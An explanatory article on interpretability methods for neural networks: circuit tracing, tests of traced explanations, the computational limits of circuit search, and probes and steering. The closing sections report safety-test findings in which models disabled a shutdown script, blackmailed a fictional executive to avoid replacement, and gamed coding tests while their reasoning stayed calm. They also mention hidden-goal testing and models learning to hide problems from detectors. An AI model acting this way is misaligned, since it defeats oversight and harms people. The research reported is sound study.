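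Researchers also graphed behaviour that the original papers hadn't covered. "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded", depending on whether "the file" is what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller found features in the small Llama model that track where clauses end, and changing them changed how the model continued the sentence. Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism in GPT-2 that researchers had already worked out. According to the joint report, mechanisms in small models are often less interesting than Haiku's, and error terms still block the important paths in many graphs.

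Researchers have also questioned whether the transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with the 18-layer model's own neurons, ignoring any neuron whose activation was below a set level, and the transcoders did substantially better on every measure they used. But the sparse neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues built in 2026 suggest that transcoders may not be needed. The two comparisons used different models, and a fixed cut-off is a crude way to choose neurons, so the earlier result doesn't rule out the later one. Tracing through neurons would avoid having to train a transcoder, and would avoid the errors a transcoder adds. Neither method explains attention, which has to be traced separately.

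Researchers have extended the method to networks that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take pictures and text. It uses an ordinary transcoder for each layer, freezes attention as Anthropic did, and relies on human experts to pick the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. Such generators refine a picture over several steps, so the transcoders also account for the current step.

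Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be the largest language model for which anyone has published a substantial set of these graphs. Anthropic hasn't said how many weights the model has. By late 2026 it was two years old and far less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

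## How to tell whether a traced explanation is correct

Researchers test an explanation by changing the network and running it again. Some of these tests are much stricter than others, and wrong explanations can pass the weaker ones.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For their circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that researchers still use:

- A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full network when everything outside it is removed or replaced.
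- It is complete if it includes every part the network uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it includes nothing the task doesn't need.

Suppose a network has one input, x, which is 0 or 1, and three neurons, a, b and c, that each copy x. The output is 1 if a or b is on, and c is not connected to the output. The output therefore always equals x. We test a proposed circuit by setting the neurons outside it to zero.

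| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | No, the output is always 0 | No | No |
| a | Yes | No, b also does the job | Yes |
| a and b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a, b and c | Yes | Yes | No, c has no effect |

The circuit containing only a gives the right output for both inputs, so faithfulness alone doesn't show that b is missing. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does, because when we remove a from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit always outputs 0 while the full network still outputs x.

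A strict version of this test repeats the comparison for every possible set of parts in the circuit. The GPT-2 circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues had to sample and search among them. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses a test that needs less computation, which removes the whole circuit and checks whether the rest of the model can still do the task. In the invented network, b can still do the task after a is removed.

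Faithfulness is usually a matter of degree. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measure it with pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. They take the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs and see how much it changes between the two prompts:

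faithfulness = change in the circuit / change in the full model

Suppose the difference is −0.4 on the plural prompt and 0.6 on the singular one, a change of 1. We then run the singular prompt again with every connection outside the circuit fixed at its value from the plural prompt. If the difference is now 0.4, the circuit's change is 0.8, and its faithfulness is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8.

A circuit that scores above 1 isn't a better explanation, because it outperforms the model it should match. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on a task it had to learn from examples in the prompt. A larger circuit of 189 heads did better alone than the whole model, while a random set of heads did far worse. The larger circuit clearly contains heads that matter, but it presumably leaves out others that work against the right answer, so it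 doesn't fully describe how the model behaves.

### Testing what the parts are supposed to do

A faithful circuit can have the wrong label on every part, because the faithfulness test only checks which parts the circuit includes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the labels as well. A researcher states which differences between inputs matter to each part. The computer then replaces each part's activation with its value from another input, chosen at random from those that should make no difference to that part. Parts outside the explanation can receive values from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should still do the task about as well as before, so a large drop in performance refutes it.

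For example, if h2 in the hand-traced network depended only on whether x1 is on, swapping its value between the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) would not change the output. The earlier patch between these inputs did change the output, so that explanation is false. h2 actually depends only on how many inputs are on, so its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be swapped without changing the output.

An explanation can also pass by claiming very little. If it treats every difference between inputs as important to every part, it allows no exchanges, so the output can't change. Researchers therefore have to consider both whether an explanation passes and how many exchanges it allows.

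Causal abstraction compares the network with a complete algorithm that has its own intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual test, called an interchange intervention:

1. Choose a step in the algorithm and the neurons that supposedly carry it out.
2. Run the network on one input, but give those neurons the values they had on a second input.
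3. Run the algorithm on the first input, but give the chosen step the value it had on the second.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The share of exchanges in which the outputs agree is called interchange-intervention accuracy. A low share refutes the claim that the network carries out the algorithm in those neurons.

This test can distinguish between algorithms even when they give the same answer as each other on every input. One way to compute "exactly one of the two" is to check whether x1 alone is on, check whether x2 alone is on, and answer 1 if either is true. If we run this algorithm on (0, 1) but take the result of the second check from (1, 0), its answer changes from 1 to 0. The hand-traced network doesn't use this algorithm, because h1 and h2 each have the same value on both inputs, so copying their values from one run to the other can't change the output.

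The test can also refute a claim about where a network stores something. Suppose someone says that, in the hand-traced network, only h1 stores the number of inputs that are on. If that were true, running the network on (1, 0) with the value of h1 from (1, 1) would change the count to 2 and the output to 0. The output is actually 2, because h2 also depends on the count and we left h2 unchanged.

### How interventions mislead

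When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts may take over its function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. In the invented network, removing only a or only b has no effect, so someone who removed parts one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews many failures of this kind, analyses a network with two such routes. Explanations that use a alone, b alone or both all pass a faithfulness test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because a and b are equally small. But a researcher can set a to 1 while x is 0. The network then outputs 1, whereas someone who thought only b mattered would predict 0. The same test on b rules out the explanation that only a matters. In a large network, it is much harder to know in advance which interventions will separate the routes.

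Altering an activation may also put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. The Dead Salmons paper cites work by Makelov and colleagues on a form of this problem that affects patching along a direction rather than patching whole neurons. Suppose neuron p copies the input but has no connection to the output, while neuron q has a strong connection to the output but is always 0. Neither neuron normally affects the output. The activations (p, q) are (0, 0) when the input is 0 and (1, 0) when it is 1.

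A researcher might look for the input in the direction that weights p and q equally. Patching only that direction from the second run into the first gives (0.5, 0.5). This turns q on and changes the output, so the direction appears to carry the input to the output. But patching both neurons completely gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the direction does not carry the input to the output.

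A replacement model may also produce the same output as the original through different computations. Matching outputs can't rule this out, because the replacement model includes error terms that correct for its differences from the original.

### Checking a method against a known answer

One way to check whether a traced explanation reaches the output by a different route than the network does is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods in a similar way on a microprocessor, whose workings were already known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this for prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons in GPT-2 small that lower the scores of years before the starting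 year and raise the scores of later ones.

Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, graphed this one prompt and examined the most influential features. It then changed the starting year and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible ending. Several features favoured larger numbers, as expected, but others didn't fit the earlier account:

- The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" favoured years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It could favour 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790.
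- Another feature affected the scores only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like an entry in a table than a comparison.
- A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- A fourth favoured even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active at words such as the "and" in "pros and cons".

Goodfire considers the result broadly encouraging because the transcoders found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. It also notes that it chose the features using a single prompt and measured each one separately, which could explain some of the mismatch. The comparison shows that a replacement model can get the right answer using features that look quite different from the known mechanism. It can't establish which description is closer to what GPT-2 does, because the original account is only partial.

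Researchers can be more certain whether an explanation is correct when a person wrote the network's algorithm. In 2023, Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, partly so that researchers could test their methods on the compiled networks. These networks are probably tidier than trained ones, though, so a method that works on them may still fail on a trained model such as GPT-2.

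### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, then searched exhaustively for explanations.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all their test data. For each one, they listed the descriptions of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

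The hand-traced network shows how one neuron can fit several descriptions. Over the four inputs, h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", h1 is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. We can rule out AND here because h1 and h2 would then both be "off" for (0, 0) and (1, 0), yet the network gives different outputs for those inputs. A network with more neurons often has enough redundant information for both labels to fit its outputs.

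Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had at least one, so even the stricter test did not distinguish between them.

When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number based on algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one explanation based on circuits.

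These counts exaggerate the variety somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. A function with only four basic inputs also provides few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation. Training the network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so more demanding tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But the problem remained with more realistic data. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

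Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether a method finds the same circuit each time. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups depending on how the sentence was phrased, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers found similar differences for the name-completion and later-year tasks.

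The model may really use different circuits for different sentences, so this problem differs slightly from the one Méloux and colleagues found. But it has a similar effect on someone reading a paper about "the circuit" for a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a published circuit depends partly on the sample of inputs and the search settings, and that researchers seldom report how much it varies.

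### When the mapping does the work

Interchange interventions are harder to set up when a network spreads one value over many neurons. Researchers then map the activations to the algorithm's variables, swap the value, and map the result back to activations. They usually allow only linear mappings, which are roughly rotations of the activation vector.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the test becomes almost meaningless without such a limit. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that does the same task, some mapping matches the two perfectly. The most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that produce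 that answer, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

They also showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a version of the name-completion task. The models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million hadn't. With complicated mappings, they reached perfect or nearly perfect interchange-intervention accuracy even for models with random weights, which can't complete any sentence sensibly.

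The match didn't always work. In a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy, roughly what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping wasn't powerful enough.

One response is to allow only linear mappings. In the name-completion experiments, these came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, so they reflected what it had learned much better than nonlinear mappings did. But some networks may store information in ways a linear mapping can't capture, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how complicated a mapping should be.

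Another safeguard is to test the mapping on cases that differ from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy dropped sharply. This safeguard seems the more useful one, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network stores information.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. One could judge an explanation only by whether it helps people predict and control the network. Defenders of patching along directions made this argument in reply to Makelov and colleagues, saying that the directions they had found were still useful for prediction and control. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities.

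Usefulness is a reasonable standard for someone who only wants to steer a model, but it is riskier for an auditor. Two explanations of a network may give the same predictions only on the inputs that someone has tried, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which always give the same predictions. If the explanations give different predictions for an unusual request, the auditor needs to know which is right.

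### Networks with random weights as a control

One way to test a traced explanation is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which can't contain a learned mechanism. If the method still finds one, the original result is much less convincing. Researchers ran a similar test of brain imaging in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers made many comparisons and deliberately didn't correct for how many they made.

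*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. A researcher makes B random copies and counts how many, n, give a score at least as high as the trained network's:

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well.

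The paper applies the test to BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes trained on its activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 randomised copies did well enough that no layer of the trained model passed the test. The words of a review already carry much of the information, and a random network doesn't destroy all of it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model learned to detect sentiment during training.

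Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a passage were the right ones. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

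But features from random networks tended to respond to only one word or a few, at every layer depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The gap in scores was also clearer for the smallest models, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer transformer. So a high average readability score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but the result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real.

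### What complete access makes possible

Many of these checks need a fully specified system. A neuroscientist can't make a mouse with normal anatomy and random synapses, or put one brain's activity into another at the same step of a computation. For a very small network, researchers can go further and test every possible circuit, or use an explanation to prove that the network has at least a certain accuracy, as Gross and colleagues did.

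Researchers can't try every combination of exchanges in a large model, and redundant parts may show their effect only when several are changed together. Researchers also have to decide which inputs to test. GPT-2 uses different circuits for different phrasings of the same simple task, so an explanation that holds for one wording of a request may not hold for another.

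## How the work of tracing grows with the size of the network

A larger model takes more computation to record, more searching to find a circuit in, and more human time to explain, but these kinds of work grow at very different rates. The computation needed to record a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights it uses. The number of possible circuits doubles with every part added. The time people spend reading depends on how many parts an explanation contains and how many outputs someone wants explained.

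### Recording a model with a trillion weights

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights, to train a sparse autoencoder. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire judged that Kimi K2 Thinking needed billions, because larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions between them.

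Goodfire ran 3 billion tokens through the model, about half as many as English Wikipedia contains, and saved the residual stream at a single layer. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens a second on each machine with eight graphics chips, so ten machines could finish in six hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the run would cost about $1,400.

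Most of the difficulty was keeping track of the data. The software that serves large models runs faster by packing tokens from unrelated texts together, cutting long texts into pieces and spreading each calculation over several chips. Goodfire had to label every saved activation with the text and position it came from, and copy the activations out without pausing the model. It also saved time by using existing text, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new text one token at a time.

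The company's own figures cover only the residual stream at one layer, leaving out the neurons and attention heads. Saving the stream at sixty layers would take about 2,000 terabytes. The volume is this large because training the autoencoder takes many examples. Saving the same sixty layers for one conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Storage is therefore not the obstacle to tracing a single output of a very large model.

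### Searching for a circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a circuit can include or leave out each one. That allows 2¹⁴⁴ circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³, even if we ignore the MLP blocks. A computer that tested a billion circuits every second would need about 7 × 10²⁶ years to test them all. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible circuits.

A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are also astronomically many routes between two cities, and navigation software finds the shortest in a moment because it can rule out most of them without looking. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether a similar shortcut exists for circuits. They studied networks made of neurons like h1 and h2, with an output of 0 or 1, and considered two questions:

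- Is there a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input?
- Is there a circuit of at most that size that does so on every possible input?

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows with the cube of the network's size, for example, doubling the network multiplies the time by eight. If the time grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of neurons, each added neuron doubles it, and the problem is intractable. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both questions are NP-hard. A tractable method for either one would also provide tractable methods for thousands of other problems, and decades of research have found none for any of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

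The proof encodes one of those other problems, the clique problem, as a neural network. The clique problem is to determine whether a group includes a certain number of people who all know each other. Suppose there are five people, six pairs of them know each other, and we are looking for a trio. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each of the six pairs, and an output neuron, for a total of 13. A pair's neuron becomes active only if the neurons for both people are active, and the output neuron becomes active only if at least three pair neurons are active.

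If the trio exists, its three people and three pairs, plus the input and output, form a working circuit of eight neurons. If no such trio exists, any three pairs involve at least four people, so the smallest circuit has at least nine neurons. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every network would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

Finding circuits is hard even if we look only for small ones. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten neurons, and doubling the size of the network multiplies that number by roughly a thousand. The multiplier is larger for larger circuits. Adolfi and colleagues proved, assuming another widely held conjecture, that no method can limit the growth in work to one fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube, for circuits of every size. Keeping the network shallow or its weights small doesn't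 help either.

### Approximate answers and easier questions

Researchers would usually be happy with a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues showed that no tractable method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and that none can meet every percentage margin a researcher might choose. They also ruled out, again assuming standard conjectures, methods that are allowed to fail in a small number of cases or with a small probability. The theorem about percentage margins doesn't exclude a method that always finds a circuit at most, say, three times the size of the smallest.

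Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to more questions and found that some were easier.

| What the researcher asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that works on one input | NP-hard |
| The smallest circuit that works on every input | NP-hard, and generally harder than the version for one input |
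| A circuit that works on one input and includes a neuron it can't do without | Tractable |
| The neurons that respond more to given examples of a concept than to other inputs | Tractable, with one run per input |

The third request is easy because the researcher can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. In the earlier invented network, a, b and c copy the input, but c isn't connected to the output. Removing a changes nothing, because b does the same job. Removing b next changes the output, so b and c form a working circuit in which b is essential. The result doesn't show that c is useless. For 1,000 neurons, this method takes at most 1,000 runs, or about ten if the researcher repeatedly halves the range of removals in which the change must occur.

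A circuit for one input can easily fail on another. Adolfi and colleagues think this, together with useless parts like c, explains why some circuits seemed faithful but later turned out not to be.

### What the theorems imply for trained networks

These worst-case results show that no tractable method works on every network, but the proofs use contrived networks that nobody would get by training a model on text. Finding the shortest route through many delivery stops is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan routes every day because real maps have structure that a program can exploit and the companies don't need the shortest route. Trained networks may also have structure that a tracing method could exploit.

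Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because little is known about what kind of search problem a trained network presents. They also point to experiments in which methods for finding circuits disagreed with each other or produced circuits that didn't behave like the model. But those failures could come from bad methods as easily as from a hard problem.

The theorems show that finding the smallest circuit is intractable even when the network is fully specified and an experimenter can change any part of it. This counts against the belief Adolfi and colleagues set out to test, that complete access makes a network easy to reverse-engineer.

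In practice, researchers give up the guarantee and estimate each part's contribution separately instead of comparing sets of parts. This takes time roughly proportional to the model's size, but it can miss parts that back each other up. Lieberum and colleagues were the first to test circuit-finding on a large model, in a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Adolfi and colleagues recommend using some knowledge of a network's structure or restricting its design. The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained are restricted in this way, but they need a lot of computation.

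### Automating the reading

If each token needs its own attribution graph and each graph takes two hours to read, a person would need 1,000 hours, about half a working year, for a 500-token reply. There also tends to be more to read in larger models, as the neuron counts for the Gemma 3 family showed.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and labelling that people had been doing by hand. The system works on neurons and needs no transcoder:

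1. It estimates how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five likeliest next tokens, and discards those that contributed very little.
2. For each remaining neuron, it calculates how much every word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate token.
3. It groups neurons that resemble each other in both respects. If two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 in their inputs but only 0.1 in their effects, it gives the pair 0.18, where a plain average would be 0.5. This helps to keep neurons with opposite effects apart.
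4. One language model writes descriptions of each group and another helps to score them by correlation, as in OpenAI's labelling of GPT-2 XL. The system keeps the best description.

The second step goes beyond the usual practice of looking at the text right where a neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers.

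Arora and colleagues tested the descriptions on eight groups that people had picked out in the circuit Llama uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert described the same groups from the same examples, and the table compares the scores.

| Group | Inputs, expert | Inputs, language model | Effects, expert | Effects, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
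| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the language model, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and kept the best, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way. Language models also did the scoring, and they may work better with descriptions written by another language model. Even so, a program that roughly matches an expert at this step could save a lot of time.

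The complete system then traced, grouped and described the neurons for a set of questions about capitals. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, the probability fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they removed the group for the first token of a capital's name, the model's top answer was "Texas". Removing most other groups one at a time made little difference.

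People had already worked out the capitals circuit, so a second test on a less familiar problem is more informative. An impatient user tells Llama that they have five pills left over and can't remember which to take next, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the share to 88%, although about a fifth of the replies were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's message, raised it to 90%.

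One label in that experiment was misleading. Setting the neurons in a group called "urgent medication reminders" to zero stopped the harmful advice completely, but Arora and colleagues think they deal with following instructions in general. A person still has to choose the number of groups, and the system doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

AI agents now do longer parts of the work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) counts it as one of the field's successes that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to do. Researchers have mostly measured how well agents do single steps. For example, the neuron descriptions that agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues were 95% accurate. To score a complete investigation, researchers need a model whose secret they already know, and Google DeepMind suggests training a hidden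 goal into a model and testing whether an agent can discover it.

Another approach is to train a language model to translate activations directly into words. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents one such system. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests working in ordinary language because neurons and autoencoder features are often hard to interpret. This approach saves the most reading, but the explanation is also the output of a neural network, so someone has to check it by intervening on the original model.

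### Whether complete tracing is a sensible aim

Some researchers doubt that a whole model can be explained, even with automation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems don't reduce to short mechanisms. Their argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's about Go, is a much weaker objection to explaining a single output.

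Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion from experience. In December 2025, it announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, because progress had been disappointing, including its own. Google DeepMind gave several reasons:

- Autoencoders still fail to reproduce part of the activations. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones missed, with no sign that the remainder will disappear.
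- Ablations don't give clean results, because backup parts compensate.
- Current models write long chains of thought and use tools, which makes their behaviour much more complicated than the choice of one token.
- Training models to be readable shows no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier models.

The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have mostly succeeded in tracing the clear structure. If the team is right, researchers could find the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin in many models without getting much closer to a complete account of any of them.

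The team also wants its research to be useful within two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might arrive by then. It now starts with a task that has a measurable result and tries the simplest method first. In 2024 it judged its autoencoders largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features, but it later found that a lower error didn't show how useful the features were.

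In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need to look inside the model. But another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

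In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who appears to be Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objected to judging research by its expected payoff, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, but thinks researchers already do plenty of it. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

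Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious goal four days later in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. He also argues that someone who doesn't know why a safety measure works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different from current ones.

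Gao cites simpler circuits as evidence of progress. GPT-2's name-completion circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while his group has explained tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is complicated, because his group trained new models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing model.

Gao expects each advance in understanding to help with the next. Sparse training can't reach frontier models, but a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, might reveal recurring patterns that help researchers make a readable GPT-2. Nobody has made a readable GPT-1 yet, so this remains a forecast. Gao also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He thinks this gives the field a clear way to measure improvement. The zero scores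 also support Google DeepMind's judgement about what is achievable soon.

One commenter on the essay expects AI systems to do much of the work, and considers a research programme promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and a large amount of AI labour. That labour would help with reading graphs and testing labels, but much less with an exhaustive search, where a million times as much labour would cover only 20 more attention heads. The commenter's argument about safety is stronger. If developers train a model until a simple detector stops finding problems, the model may learn to hide them, and a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

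Another commenter questions whether full understanding is possible, because no person could keep in mind everything a large model has learned about the world. A person might look up only the details needed for one question, but would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The objection seems right about certainty, but it doesn't settle how far researchers can improve their partial explanations.

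Horvitz and West (2026) warn that AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than people's understanding of those systems. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (July 2025), Goodfire is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools, but asks whether they will do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

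## What researchers now learn from the internals and outputs of frontier models

Companies release models that nobody has traced completely, and before each release they must judge whether the model is safe enough. They ask narrower questions than how the whole model works, such as whether it treats a conversation as a test or why it ignored the result of a calculation. Researchers can look for answers in the model's internals (its weights and activations), which often only the developer can read. They can also look at its outputs, which include its replies, its chain of thought and, for an agent, the log of its actions.

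### Probes and steering

One simple way to make a linear probe for a property is to average the activations for examples with the property and for examples without it, then subtract the second average from the first. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and their average is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0). To score a new message, the probe multiplies the message's first activation by 2 and its second by 0, then adds the results. Activations of (2.6, 0.4) score 5.2, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 6 than to the harmless average's score of 2.

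A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. If every later weight that multiplies the first number is zero, this probe still works, even though the number has no effect on the output.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behavior. The researcher adds a multiple of (2, 0) to the stream and lets the model continue. If the model then refuses harmless requests, later layers respond to that direction. Chawla and Dhiman found that adding random vectors can also change a model's replies, so a careful test compares the result with the effect of random vectors of the same size.

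### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a study that used both methods. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of activations typical of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

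A pattern found this way might respond only to emotional language. To check, the researchers varied only the dose in messages where a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

The researchers also had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to choose tasks that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering the model with one of those vectors while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

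The best-known experiment used a test for blackmail. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it. It also learned that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. (The released version rarely blackmails anyone in these tests.)

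Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate push made blackmail more common, but with a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to use for blackmail. So strengthening an emotion vector doesn't always make the same behaviour more common.

In another test, the model had to write a program that ran faster than any honest solution could. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem. Steering with this vector again increased cheating. In some of these runs the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

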